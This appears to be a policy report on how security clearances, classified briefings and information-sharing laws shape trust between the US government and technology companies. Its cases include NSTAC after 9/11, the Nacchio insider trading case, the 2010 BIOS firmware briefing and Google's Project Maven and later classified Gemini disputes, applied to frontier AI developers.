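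The NCS already had a partial remedy in its Government Emergency Telecommunications Service, which gave officials and others with emergency duties a personal number that gave their calls priority. In the immediate aftermath, NCS staff used telephones, email and anything else that worked to remind key officials and companies to use their priority calling cards, Nextgov reported. They also kept four sites, including the NCC, running around the clock and issued more than 1,000 emergency numbers by the end of the month. People made over 10,000 priority calls in the two cities, and more than 95 percent got through on the wired networks.

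Between 11 and 30 September, the National Communications System (NCS) received 552 requests from 46 organisations for priority installation of lines. The Federal Reserve Board made 83 of these, the FBI 74 and the Port Authority of New York 53. The NCS did not say in its account of the response how long carriers took to fill the requests, so the figures show heavy demand for the programme but not how well it worked.

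The repairs depended on the companies. Verizon (2001) announced that public safety officials had let its staff back into the damaged switching centre on 12 September. Its technicians ran new cables out of the windows and spliced them by hand to undamaged lines a few blocks away, and about 3,000 technicians and managers worked on the restoration, according to eWeek's *Verizon*. The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 17 September. eWeek's *Some NYC Lines Still Dark; Firms Turn to VoIP* (2001) reported that Verizon had restored more than 90 percent of its lost lines by 12 November, but that some businesses had grown tired of waiting and bought internet telephone services.

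It is hard to know how much slower this would have been without the NCC. Brenton Greene, the NCS's deputy manager, later said the main obstacles included getting access to the attack sites and coordinating more than 40 companies, according to Route Fifty's *Disaster net met 9-11 comm need* (2002). A joint centre can plausibly help with both problems, but Verizon would have tried to repair its own switching centre anyway.

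### Clearances and working relationships

Clearances probably contributed little to the repairs, because officials did not need to reveal secrets to rank telephone lines, issue calling numbers or get crews past police barriers. Clearances would have been more useful beforehand, when companies and agencies planned for a nuclear attack or for keeping the government running after one. They may also have made it easier for company staff to work in a defence building.

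NSTAC emphasised personal trust, writing that the centre was valuable in a crisis because people on both sides already knew each other. This is partly the companies' own opinion of an arrangement they helped design, but events after 2001 provide some evidence for it. By NSTAC's count, membership grew from 16 companies to 36 after the 2001 attacks, and the newcomers made members more reluctant to share information. Some companies feared that revealing weaknesses in front of strangers would expose their customers. The centre still kept growing, to 53 companies by March 2010, according to NSTAC.

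Familiarity also had limits during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The NCS had moved from the Pentagon to the new Department of Homeland Security two years earlier, and its authority had become less clear. During the hurricane, the FCC and the military's Northern Command took on roles that people at the NCC had not expected. Many requests from companies went unanswered because nobody had a working procedure for passing them to someone who could decide. The NCC still had its office and experienced members, but they did not know whose instructions came first, and more clearances would not have solved that problem.

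Clearances might matter more in an AI emergency than in a telephone outage. Everyone can see that the telephones are down after a storm, but an AI developer may not know about a break-in until an intelligence agency warns it, and a clearance may matter for receiving that warning. After that, the telephone companies' experience suggests that the developer would gain more from a known contact at each agency and a clear rule about who gives instructions than from a clearance.

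### Joseph Nacchio and the secrets of Qwest

An executive's duties to shareholders can conflict with the promise of secrecy that comes with a security clearance. Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the Denver telephone company Qwest and a member of the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), became the best-known example when prosecutors charged him with insider trading.

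In September 2000, Nacchio publicly forecast that Qwest would earn revenue of $21.3 billion to $21.7 billion in 2001. Company analysts warned that revenue could fall $900 million short of the lower figure. Qwest was relying on one-off sales of capacity on its fibre-optic network, and in April 2001 executives told Nacchio that this market was drying up. Between 26 April and 15 May he sold 1,255,000 shares. He cut the forecast by $1 billion on 10 September, and by 21 September the share price was 60 percent below its January level.

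Nacchio's lawyers wanted to argue that he was confident about Qwest when he sold shares, and so was not selling to escape a fall in the price. Nextgov's *Fight Over Classified-Info Trial Defense* (2007) cited a Wall Street Journal report that they attributed his confidence to classified information about large national security contracts he expected Qwest to win.

In court papers released after the trial, Nacchio alleged that the NSA had asked Qwest to join a secret programme more than six months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that Qwest had refused because its top lawyer considered the programme illegal. He suggested that the government retaliated by cancelling a contract, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*. Censors had removed the details of the programme from the papers, but Nacchio's lawyer had said earlier that it involved Americans' telephone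 records. Nacchio said a meeting took place at NSA headquarters on 27 February 2001, according to 5280's *Nacchio, Qwest and NSA Warrantless Surveillance Demands*.

The two parts of this story are consistent only if Nacchio did not yet know in late April that the government had turned against Qwest. If he knew, the lost contract would have given him another reason to sell. The jury never considered the point, because the trial judge, Edward Nottingham, ruled that the classified information was irrelevant.

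Prosecutors built their case on ordinary business information, none of it classified. They said that Nacchio knew how heavily Qwest depended on one-off sales and that this endangered its forecast, and that he sold shares to people who did not know this. Investors had repeatedly asked Qwest to report its one-off revenue separately from its regular revenue, and Nacchio, who had the final say, had declined. In April 2007 the jury convicted him on 19 counts covering his sales in April and May, and acquitted him on the other 23. Nottingham sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to give up more than $52 million.

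On appeal, Nacchio argued that the secret good news should have counted in his favour. Judge McConnell, writing for a three-judge panel in *United States v. Nacchio* (2008), rejected this argument. He wrote that a company insider with important information he cannot reveal must not trade, whether the information is good or bad. If the insider weighs one secret against another and then trades, "he has violated the law in two respects, not none". The panel still ordered a new trial because Nottingham had wrongly excluded an expert witness on economics. The full court reversed that order in 2009 and upheld the conviction, according to Business Crimes Bulletin's *En Banc Tenth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Qwest CEO* (2009). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

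Technology Liberation Front's *So Much for Relying on Valleywag* (2008) was among the commentaries that disputed the panel's view of the classified evidence. There is a reasonable argument for their position. If the good news cancelled out the bad, a buyer who knew everything might have paid the same price, so Nacchio would have gained nothing from his secrets. But shareholders and juries would find that claim very hard to check. The court's rule is also easy to obey, since an executive with secret news, good or bad, can keep his shares.

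McConnell's reasoning would have defeated Nacchio's argument even if the contracts had been ordinary commercial secrets, although people sometimes describe the case as one in which secrecy prevented a man from defending himself. The procedure for classified evidence did put him at a disadvantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Tutorial on the Classified Information Procedures Act* explains that, under the 1980 act, a defendant must tell the prosecution and the judge in advance which classified evidence he intends to use. Congress wanted to stop defendants from threatening to reveal secrets unless the government dropped the charges. The courts did not need to decide whether the allegation of retaliation was true, so it remains unresolved.

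The case does show a practical problem for cleared officers. Executives can normally sell shares safely under a fixed plan if they have no important inside information when they adopt it. Qwest's general counsel had to confirm that an executive had none before he approved a plan. A general counsel who lacks the right clearance or need to know cannot make that judgement about a classified contract, and the executive may not tell him that there is anything to judge. Nacchio's account implies that Qwest's top lawyer knew about the NSA's request, so Qwest may have avoided this problem, but an AI developer with only one cleared officer might not avoid it.

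If that officer learns in a classified briefing that foreign spies have copied the company's most valuable model, she cannot tell investors, and she should not sell her shares until the news is public, which may take years. If she abruptly cancels a planned sale, investors may guess that something is wrong. The company could reduce this risk by restricting share sales by cleared officers from the start and getting one of its lawyers cleared. It would also need to be careful with public forecasts, since she could not explain one that depended on classified information.

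Nacchio's allegation, true or not, also bears on the trust gap. An executive who joins secret planning to receive warnings may worry that the same agencies will ask for help with surveillance and punish a refusal by withholding contracts, and a clearance does not reduce that worry.

### What remains of the system

President Obama dissolved the NCS in 2012. The Department of Homeland Security kept the system's priority calling and repair programmes, along with the NCC, which it renamed the National Coordinating Center for Communications.

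NSTAC also still exists. In September 2025, President Trump extended it until 30 September 2027 through the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), though the extension does not appoint anyone to the committee. *Trump executive order renews efforts under national security advisory committee* (Friedman, 2025) noted that NSTAC's recent reports dealt with software assurance and with "zero trust", an approach to security in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. The 1982 order reserved seats for people with expertise in telecommunications. But Microsoft had a seat on the task force that wrote the 2006 review, so a president could probably find a way to appoint the head of a frontier developer to NSTAC.

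## Classified cyber threat briefings for company executives since 2008

NSTAC gave telephone companies a way to plan for emergencies with the government. In October 2008, officials worried about foreign investment in American technology began to set up a similar forum for companies that make computers, chips and software. Gordon England, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, had already been holding informal round tables with industry. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and ODNI sponsored the new group, the Enduring Security Framework, and its leaders first met in January 2009.

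The group works at three levels, according to a booklet by the Enduring Security Framework (2024). Chief executives meet top officials, including the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, to set the direction. Chief technology officers oversee the projects with the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps companies protect their networks. Panels of specialists from government and industry do the technical work. Most projects have taken months or years, so the group is better suited to fixing a weakness in a whole class of products than to stopping an attack in progress.

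The chief executives came to Washington two or three times a year for classified briefings, Tom Gjelten of NPR reported in KUNC's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012). Officials read them in at the Top Secret level for one day. The briefings covered weapons that could be used against the executives' companies, including some that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command had built to use against America's adversaries. General Keith Alexander, who led both organisations, reasoned that if his staff could build such tools, skilled people elsewhere could too.

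### The 2010 firmware briefing

At one of these meetings, in spring 2010, officials told the executives, "We can turn your computer into a brick," a participant recalled to NPR. They were describing an attack on firmware, the low-level software that controls a machine's hardware. In a personal computer, firmware called the basic input/output system (BIOS) starts the machine and then loads an operating system such as Windows. Manufacturers sometimes issue BIOS updates, and an attacker who gets a computer to accept a false one can overwrite the BIOS with nonsense, which stops the machine from starting. Reinstalling Windows doesn't help because the computer never gets far enough to load it, and each machine has to be repaired individually.

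According to NPR's sources, the manufacturers already knew about the design weakness but had not realised that an attacker who got into a machine could use the flaw to destroy it. After the briefing, they ordered changes to their products. The Enduring Security Framework dates its BIOS project from September 2010 to June 2011. The panel wrote security requirements for the BIOS on personal computers and servers, and a method for a machine to report whether anyone had altered its firmware. In April 2011, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, published guidelines on BIOS protection. These called for computers to reject updates that lacked a valid digital signature, and any engineer could read them without a clearance.

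Emails that the NSA later released are firmer evidence than the accounts of unnamed participants. In June 2012, General Alexander invited Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, to a meeting (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012). Alexander wrote that the group had completed an effort to secure the BIOS of business computers, mainly with Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft. He had an interest in making the project sound successful, but he is unlikely to have invented it, since Schmidt could have asked any of those companies.

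The claim that a foreign government was about to use the flaw has much weaker support. In his email, Alexander mentioned only "a threat in that area". NPR reported that the warning came from research into the design flaw, which had shown what an adversary could conceivably do. In December 2013, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a more dramatic account in a segment on the NSA, which was then under heavy criticism over Edward Snowden's disclosures about its surveillance. Debora Plunkett, who directed the agency's cyber defence, said an analyst had seen that a nation state intended to develop and use the capability. According to a transcript quoted in emptywheel's *Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up* (2017), the programme attributed the plot to China, citing security experts who had been briefed on the operation.

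Outside specialists were sceptical. InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts* quoted a blog post by Graham of Errata Security, who argued that the agency would have stated anything momentous plainly and had used jargon to suggest more than it said. The article also noted that the correspondent, John Miller, had worked for ODNI and the FBI. These are reasons for doubt, but they don't show that the plot was false, since an agency may well find a weakness through research and later intercept a message about it.

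It is therefore fairly certain that the companies changed their computers after a classified warning, and that the weakness was real. The claim that they prevented an attack relies on the word of officials. The booklet quotes Anne Neuberger, the group's first chief, as saying that it protected millions of machines from an imminent threat, but gives no evidence of how imminent the threat was.

The briefers worked for agencies that also break into computers. A manufacturer could be grateful to learn of one flaw and still wonder how many others the NSA was keeping for its own use. Being read in did not entitle the executive to an answer, so a successful warning could leave part of the trust gap unchanged.

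### Clearances for people without government contracts

An executive who wants more than a day's access may be able to get a clearance through DHS. In 2006 the department started a programme for people who protect critical infrastructure but don't work for the government or its contractors. Larkfield, the hypothetical start-up with no classified contract, could in principle have used this route if a federal official had been willing to nominate its chief executive.

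DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) sets out the steps. The official and the candidate complete a short form that gives the candidate's job and the reason for the request. An assistant secretary at DHS must approve the request before the department collects the candidate's Social Security number and opens the SF-86 questionnaire. DHS's chief security officer makes the final decision. The programme normally leads only to a Secret clearance.

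DHS later widened the programme to include state, local and tribal officials. CISA estimated in *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022) that it would receive 550 requests a year, down from an earlier estimate of 660. Candidates generally qualify by belonging to an industry council for their sector or by having a job protecting infrastructure. The chief executive of an AI developer may meet neither condition, but the law also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security include anyone else the Secretary considers appropriate. The government could therefore probably start clearing such executives to receive warnings without new legislation.

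Two orders by President Obama shaped this system. Executive Order 13549, from August 2010, put DHS in charge of common rules for sharing classified information with states, local governments, tribes and companies. It capped access at the Secret level unless the sponsoring agency found, case by case, that a person had a demonstrated need for higher access. Section 4(d) of Executive Order 13636, from February 2013, required DHS to expedite clearances for staff of critical infrastructure companies, starting with companies where a cyberattack could cause a regional or national catastrophe.

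The 2013 order set no target time for a clearance, and in 2017 NIAC still found waits of more than a year. The order also barred DHS from placing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services on the list of the most critical infrastructure. Technology companies had reasons to welcome that exclusion, because being listed might have led to regulation. But the exclusion would also have made it hard for a developer best known for a chatbot to claim priority for its clearances.

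Defence contractors have a separate voluntary programme for exchanging cyber threat information with the Pentagon. The department's Cyber Crime Center analyses the reports and sends companies information they can act on. Until 2024 a contractor needed a facility clearance to join. The Pentagon then opened the programme to companies that hold certain sensitive but unclassified defence information, which greatly increased the number eligible. The clearance requirement had excluded many small suppliers that are attractive targets even though they never handle classified documents.

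### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies also need protection when they give information to the government. If a developer finds malicious software on a server that holds customer records and sends the affected files to CISA, a customer might sue it for disclosing personal data, or a regulator might use the report to penalise it. The 2015 Act shields companies from such consequences when they share threat information voluntarily and follow its rules, such as removing personal details unrelated to the threat. The Act also authorises agencies to share classified indicators, such as the technical traces of an attack, with company representatives who have the appropriate clearances, according to the Energy Department inspector general's *The Department of Energy's Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2022).

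Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has since let it lapse twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, but the firm warned that the lapses and short renewals made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the Act.

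In September 2026, Congress extended the Act only until 11 December through a short-term funding bill, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. In early December, negotiators were still discussing another funding bill that would last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*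 (2026). That bill could extend the Act again.

Officials could keep giving executives classified briefings during another lapse, because CISA cites the Homeland Security Act and several executive orders as its authority for processing clearances. The greater danger is that companies would share less with the government. Industry groups have raised this concern about the Treasury Department's Gold Eagle initiative, a new clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, which they say depends on the protections that would lapse.

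### What the inspectors measured

The 2015 Act also required inspectors general to report every two years on how agencies were carrying it out. The latest joint review, the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), covers 2023 and 2024. Inspectors general at six departments and the intelligence community each assessed their own part of the government, and the intelligence community's inspector general combined the results. They concluded that sharing had improved and that agencies had classified information properly and authorised private-sector clearances as needed. They identified barriers to sharing but made no recommendations. Government Executive (2024) reported a similar mix of progress and obstacles in the review of 2021 and 2022.

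The Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) has more useful numbers. It covers CISA's private-sector clearances and Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that sends unclassified technical details of attacks directly between participants' computers.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Active private-sector clearances at CISA | 1,819 | 1,991 |
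| Clearances newly granted | 256 | 396 |
| Participants in the automated service from outside the federal government | 71 | 87 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

CISA granted 396 new clearances in 2024, but the total rose by only 172. If both totals are year-end counts, more than 200 clearances must have ended that year, perhaps because people changed jobs. Some company staff hold clearances through defence contracts, so CISA's count understates how many people could hear a classified warning. Even so, 1,991 clearances are enough for fewer than 1,000 organisations to have the minimum of two cleared people that NIAC recommends.

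The automated service had 252 participants from outside the federal government in 2020, but that number had fallen by almost two thirds by 2024. The jump in shared information came mainly from one cybersecurity company, which supplied 89 percent of the material in the public collection. The inspector asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, all of them private organisations. Those 10 found the service useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to it probably would not have answered.

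In 2017, inspectors had also questioned the quality of the information. They found that the service's fixed data fields left out important details about particular attacks and the methods behind them, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. Unclassified information can reach more people, as critics of clearances point out, but it is not yet clear from this service how well that works in practice.

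The effect of the classified briefings is harder to judge. Under the Act, inspectors must count clearances, check whether agencies classify information correctly and review what the government does with the information it receives, but they need not find out whether a company repaired anything after a classified briefing. An agency could therefore clear more people every year and satisfy its inspectors without knowing whether the briefings were useful.

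### State election officials

Warnings also failed to reach some state election officials after Russian hackers targeted American election systems in 2016. In September 2017, DHS told election officials in 21 states that hackers had targeted systems there. In some cases, it had previously told the organisation that ran the affected system but not the state's chief election official. Companies can have the reverse problem, because an executive who hears a secret warning may be unable to tell technical staff.

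DHS designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017 and later offered clearances to up to three officials in each state. In March 2018, less than eight months before the midterm elections, Secretary of Homeland Security Kirstjen Nielsen told the Senate Intelligence Committee that only about 20 of some 150 officials had received full clearances. The whole government had a clearance backlog at the time, and even the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took an average of 380 days (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). The election officials were generally seeking Secret clearances, which are quicker but also require investigators.

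Before the vetting was finished, federal agencies used one-day read-ins to give secretaries of state and election directors a classified briefing in February 2018, when many of them were in Washington for a conference. This worked because the agencies could schedule it in advance and the audience was small and easy to identify. If DHS had discovered a new attack on the eve of the election, it could hardly have brought officials from 50 states to a secure room in time, and would have needed a warning it could give over an ordinary telephone.

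### Passing a warning on

Executives often complain that classified briefings contain nothing they can use, because they are not allowed to share the secret parts with the uncleared engineers who must act on them. Mike McConnell, a former Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged the problem in 2012 when he asked how the government could share such information with companies "at the unclassified level in real time".

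The usual reply is that an executive needs the warning more than the details, and the firmware case supports this. A chief executive who learned that an attacker could destroy the company's computers could order engineers to secure the BIOS without naming a foreign government or describing how the NSA had learned of the threat. The engineers already knew about the design weakness but had lacked a reason to treat it as urgent, and an executive's order could provide one.

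Richard Bejtlich, then chief security officer at the security company Mandiant, told NPR about another chief executive who had found a briefing by Alexander life-changing. Bejtlich thought this executive should already have known about the threats. If he was right, the company's security staff might have been able to give much of the same warning without a classified briefing. Executives may listen more closely to a general with secret evidence than to a security manager asking for a larger budget, but a classified briefing takes a lot of resources if its main benefit is getting an executive's attention.

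By 2012 the Enduring Security Framework was also involving engineers before executives heard the secret evidence. Alexander told Schmidt that a group drawn mainly from Google, Apple and Microsoft had agreed on principles for securing mobile devices. He explained that at that stage of a project, the group would brief chief executives on the threat and ask them to commit their companies to the work. He invited Schmidt to a four-hour meeting in a secure facility near San Jose airport. Schmidt declined because he expected to be on the East Coast, although Google's engineers had already taken part.

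With this approach, nobody has to pass technical secrets from the briefing to the engineers, who already know what to build. The executive only has to approve the money and staff. However, the approach takes months of preparation and works only if engineers can discuss the fix openly or among cleared colleagues. When an attack is already under way, a company may have neither the time to prepare nor a fix that its engineers can discuss in either way.

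Suppose an agency learns from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service is using one employee's account to copy a frontier developer's newest model. The agency tells the chief executive whose account it is, but says the name is classified because it could reveal the source. Her security team needs the name, but she is not allowed to share it with them. She can instead order every employee to replace their passwords and security keys. This may lock the intruder out, but it will interrupt work across the company and may alert him before investigators can see what he took. New passwords will achieve nothing if the employee is helping the foreign service willingly.

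In such a case the complaint is justified, and clearing only the chief executive helps little. Clearing a senior engineer as well would help if that person could inspect the account without involving uncleared colleagues. The agency would do better still to issue a tearline that gave the account name but omitted its source. The Treasury Department already does something like this for banks. Its intelligence office verifies cyber threat information, and other staff rewrite it at an unclassified level before sharing it with companies.

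The 2013 executive order offered another solution by expanding Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a programme in which the government gives cleared network providers classified descriptions of malicious traffic. The providers use these to filter their customers' traffic, and the customers never see the classified information. This can stop a known attack on many companies at once, but it would not identify a disloyal employee or persuade a chief executive to delay a product.

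An executive who acts on a warning without knowing all the details must also decide whether to believe it. In the firmware case, manufacturers could test whether a false update would disable a computer, even if they couldn't check the intelligence about who might send one. A developer told that a foreign service will steal its model next month may have nothing to test. The agency might be right, or it might be exaggerating to get a security measure it has wanted for years. An executive is more likely to trust officials whose earlier warnings were accurate, but secrecy can prevent her from finding out whether they were.

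Officials could make the briefings more useful by deciding beforehand what executives may tell their staff. A short unclassified instruction, written with an engineer who knows the systems, would let the company start work the same day. If the agency cannot write one, the executive will probably be unable to act on the briefing.

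## Defence work and technology staff, from Project Maven to Detachment 201

A chief executive who trusts the Pentagon still needs engineers willing to do military work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's contract for Project Maven, a military program, and Google let the contract lapse. The dispute became the best-known example of the trust gap, although it had little to do with clearances.

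### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Global News reported that it wanted to turn the data into "actionable intelligence and insights". Google's part was a pilot that used TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to recognise objects such as vehicles in the footage. The software flagged images, and human analysts reviewed them.

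Google described its work on Project Maven as "non-offensive", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Many employees disagreed, because an analyst who finds a vehicle sooner may help a drone crew attack it sooner.

Many Google employees learned of the contract from colleagues or the press. News of it was already spreading on an internal mailing list when the technology site Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018, in a story that Gray recounted in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018). By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reports that dozens of them were senior engineers. The signatories asked Pichai to cancel the project and publish a policy that neither Google nor its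 contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The Software Ethics Casebook puts the final number of signatures at nearly 4,000 and says that about a dozen employees resigned in May. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 80,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty signed.

On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later, Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google also said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, as Casilli (2018) noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing*. Casilli had signed a letter from academics supporting the employees.

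The protesters changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven without the company. Palantir, a data analysis company with long-standing military and intelligence customers, took over the work, according to Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l’usage militaire de son IA* (2026).

### Secrecy inside Google

Poor communication was probably not the main reason for the protest, although a Google spokesman blamed it. He said most people had signed the letter before the company had an opportunity to explain the project, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But hundreds more signed after Greene defended the contract at a companywide meeting, and some left the company. The signers also objected to warfare technology of any kind, so a fuller account of this contract would probably not have satisfied them.

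Secrecy probably made the dispute worse. Greene told staff the contract was worth about $9 million, but The Intercept later reported that Google's sales team had expected the work to bring in as much as $250 million a year. The New York Times published an email from Fei-Fei Li, then the chief AI scientist in Google's cloud business, advising colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when they announced the contract. Employees who read these reports had good reason to doubt what managers told them about military work.

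No security rule required Google to keep its Project Maven contract from its staff. The company said its software worked on unclassified data, and it could have told employees when it won the contract. A security clearance for Pichai would not have helped, because he already knew the facts his employees wanted.

### Google's return to military work

Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, justified the change by citing global competition for AI leadership. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it did not rule out any particular use.

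In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gave its whole workforce access to Google's Gemini models. In March 2026 it added Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks with less supervision, for about three million people. Clubic reported that the service and the agents worked only on unclassified systems, and that Google was by then negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". It had broken with the AI developer Anthropic over that wording in February. Google reportedly proposed limits in the contract on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons without human control.

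On 27 April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* puts the number at more than 560, perhaps from an earlier count. About two fifths worked at DeepMind and a similar share in the cloud business. Their argument was more specific than the 2018 letter's. They argued that because a classified network has no connection to the public internet, Google could not see what military users asked Gemini, what it answered or what they did next. Even if the Pentagon agreed to limits, Google could not check whether it kept to them.

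This is a strong argument, and clearances answer only part of it. Google could ask the Pentagon to let a few cleared employees inspect how it used Gemini, but the other 600 would have to take their word for what they found. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in Britain who signed the letter, told Bloomberg that the company was already asking staff to trust its leaders to negotiate good contracts, but that everything was still very vague.

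The letter did not stop the deal. On 1 May the Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In June a Google director resigned over the company's military contracts, Collins reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026). In October the BBC spoke to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind over military work or were preparing to leave, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

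In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former researcher Alex Turner writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that the company then quietly signed the deal. Hassabis still maintained that the company's AI principles had not changed. Turner campaigned against the deal, so his account gives one side, but other employees complained of similar vagueness.

The 2026 letter drew far fewer signatures than the 2018 letter. Alphabet now has more than 180,000 employees, so about one in 300 signed. Some of Google's staff have probably grown comfortable with military work, but fear of retaliation may also have kept the number down. A third of the signers asked for anonymity for that reason, and Google had dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Others who felt strongly may already have left. The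 low count therefore shows only that fewer people were willing to object by name, though the company's managers may care about that more than what employees think privately.

### What surveys found

Petitions attract the people who care most. Surveys should give a better idea of what the rest think, but the two main ones are several years old.

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of 160 American AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Asked about Pentagon-funded projects, 38 percent felt positive about such work, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative. Respondents found interesting research and the chance to do good the most compelling reasons to take part.

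Only 27 percent of respondents had ever worked directly on a Pentagon-funded project. CSET argued that many of the Pentagon's efforts "remain shrouded in mystery" and that this leads AI professionals to question its motives. Some respondents imagined that any collaboration would mean building autonomous killer drones. More openness about ordinary projects might reassure them, but it would not reassure someone who objects to the drones the Pentagon operates.

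CSET sent the questionnaire to several thousand people, and the great majority did not reply. Those who did may have been unusually interested in defence work or unusually hostile to it. The survey also left out some of the most disputed uses, such as weapons that choose their own targets, so its results may understate the disagreement.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021 and published the results in 2022. It questioned 1,178 software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and traditional defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments. RAND concluded that there was no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. More than 66 percent of each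 group regarded cyberattacks as a threat, but at least a third of the engineers at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, two Pentagon offices paid for the RAND study. That is a reason for some caution, because they would have welcomed the finding that engineers were willing to work with them. However, RAND also reported discomfort with lethal uses, which its sponsors would have liked less. CSET compared the two surveys and found that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on defence projects, and that their views depended on what the military would do with the results.

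The surveys therefore suggest that the disagreement was limited to certain uses, mainly lethal ones. The 2026 letter is partly consistent with this. Its signers named autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as their main concerns, and asked Google to refuse other classified work because they saw no other way to rule out those uses. However, both surveys predate ChatGPT and the AI models the Pentagon is now buying, so opinions may have changed since, in either direction.

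Even a narrow disagreement can endanger a whole contract. An engineer may be happy for Gemini to plan deliveries of spare parts but not to choose targets. She can support a contract that lists permitted uses and leaves out targeting, but if the contract allows all lawful uses, she has to accept both or oppose both. The Pentagon prefers the broad wording because it does not want a supplier to interrupt a military operation over a dispute about which uses the contract covers.

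### Different working habits

Some engineers have no moral objection to defence work but dislike how the Pentagon operates. In the past the military paid for much of the research in advanced technology and could expect suppliers to adapt to its way of working. *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* (Voss and Ryseff, 2022) points out that large software companies now employ much of the relevant talent and earn most of their money elsewhere. Their engineers can turn down military projects and still have plenty of interesting work.

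Secrecy limits how engineers can share their results. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, which most current language models use. Publication let people everywhere test and improve the design, and it helped the researchers' careers. An engineer on a secret drone programme who finds a better way to recognise lorries cannot publish it. She may be unable to explain it even to her manager at an annual review, because the manager might lack a clearance or a need to know. This difference has narrowed since 2017, as frontier developers now keep many details of their newest models secret for commercial reasons, but their staff still expect to discuss most problems freely with colleagues.

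Technology companies and the military also work at different speeds. A software company can correct a fault for millions of users in an afternoon. Companies that wanted to test equipment on an Army range could wait up to 18 months, according to Military Times' *‘We’ve drowned ourselves in buzzwords’* (2026). Officials say a new online booking system can cut the wait to 30 days. Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, likewise name bureaucracy and military procurement among the main barriers to the military's use of AI.

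The Army has complaints about companies too. In October 2026 its acting secretary, Adam Telle, said that everything the Army bought from then on must have an open architecture, meaning that other companies' equipment can connect to it. He objected to having to call a contractor to decode the Army's own data. Faster procurement would not resolve this complaint, because companies often make money by controlling this kind of access.

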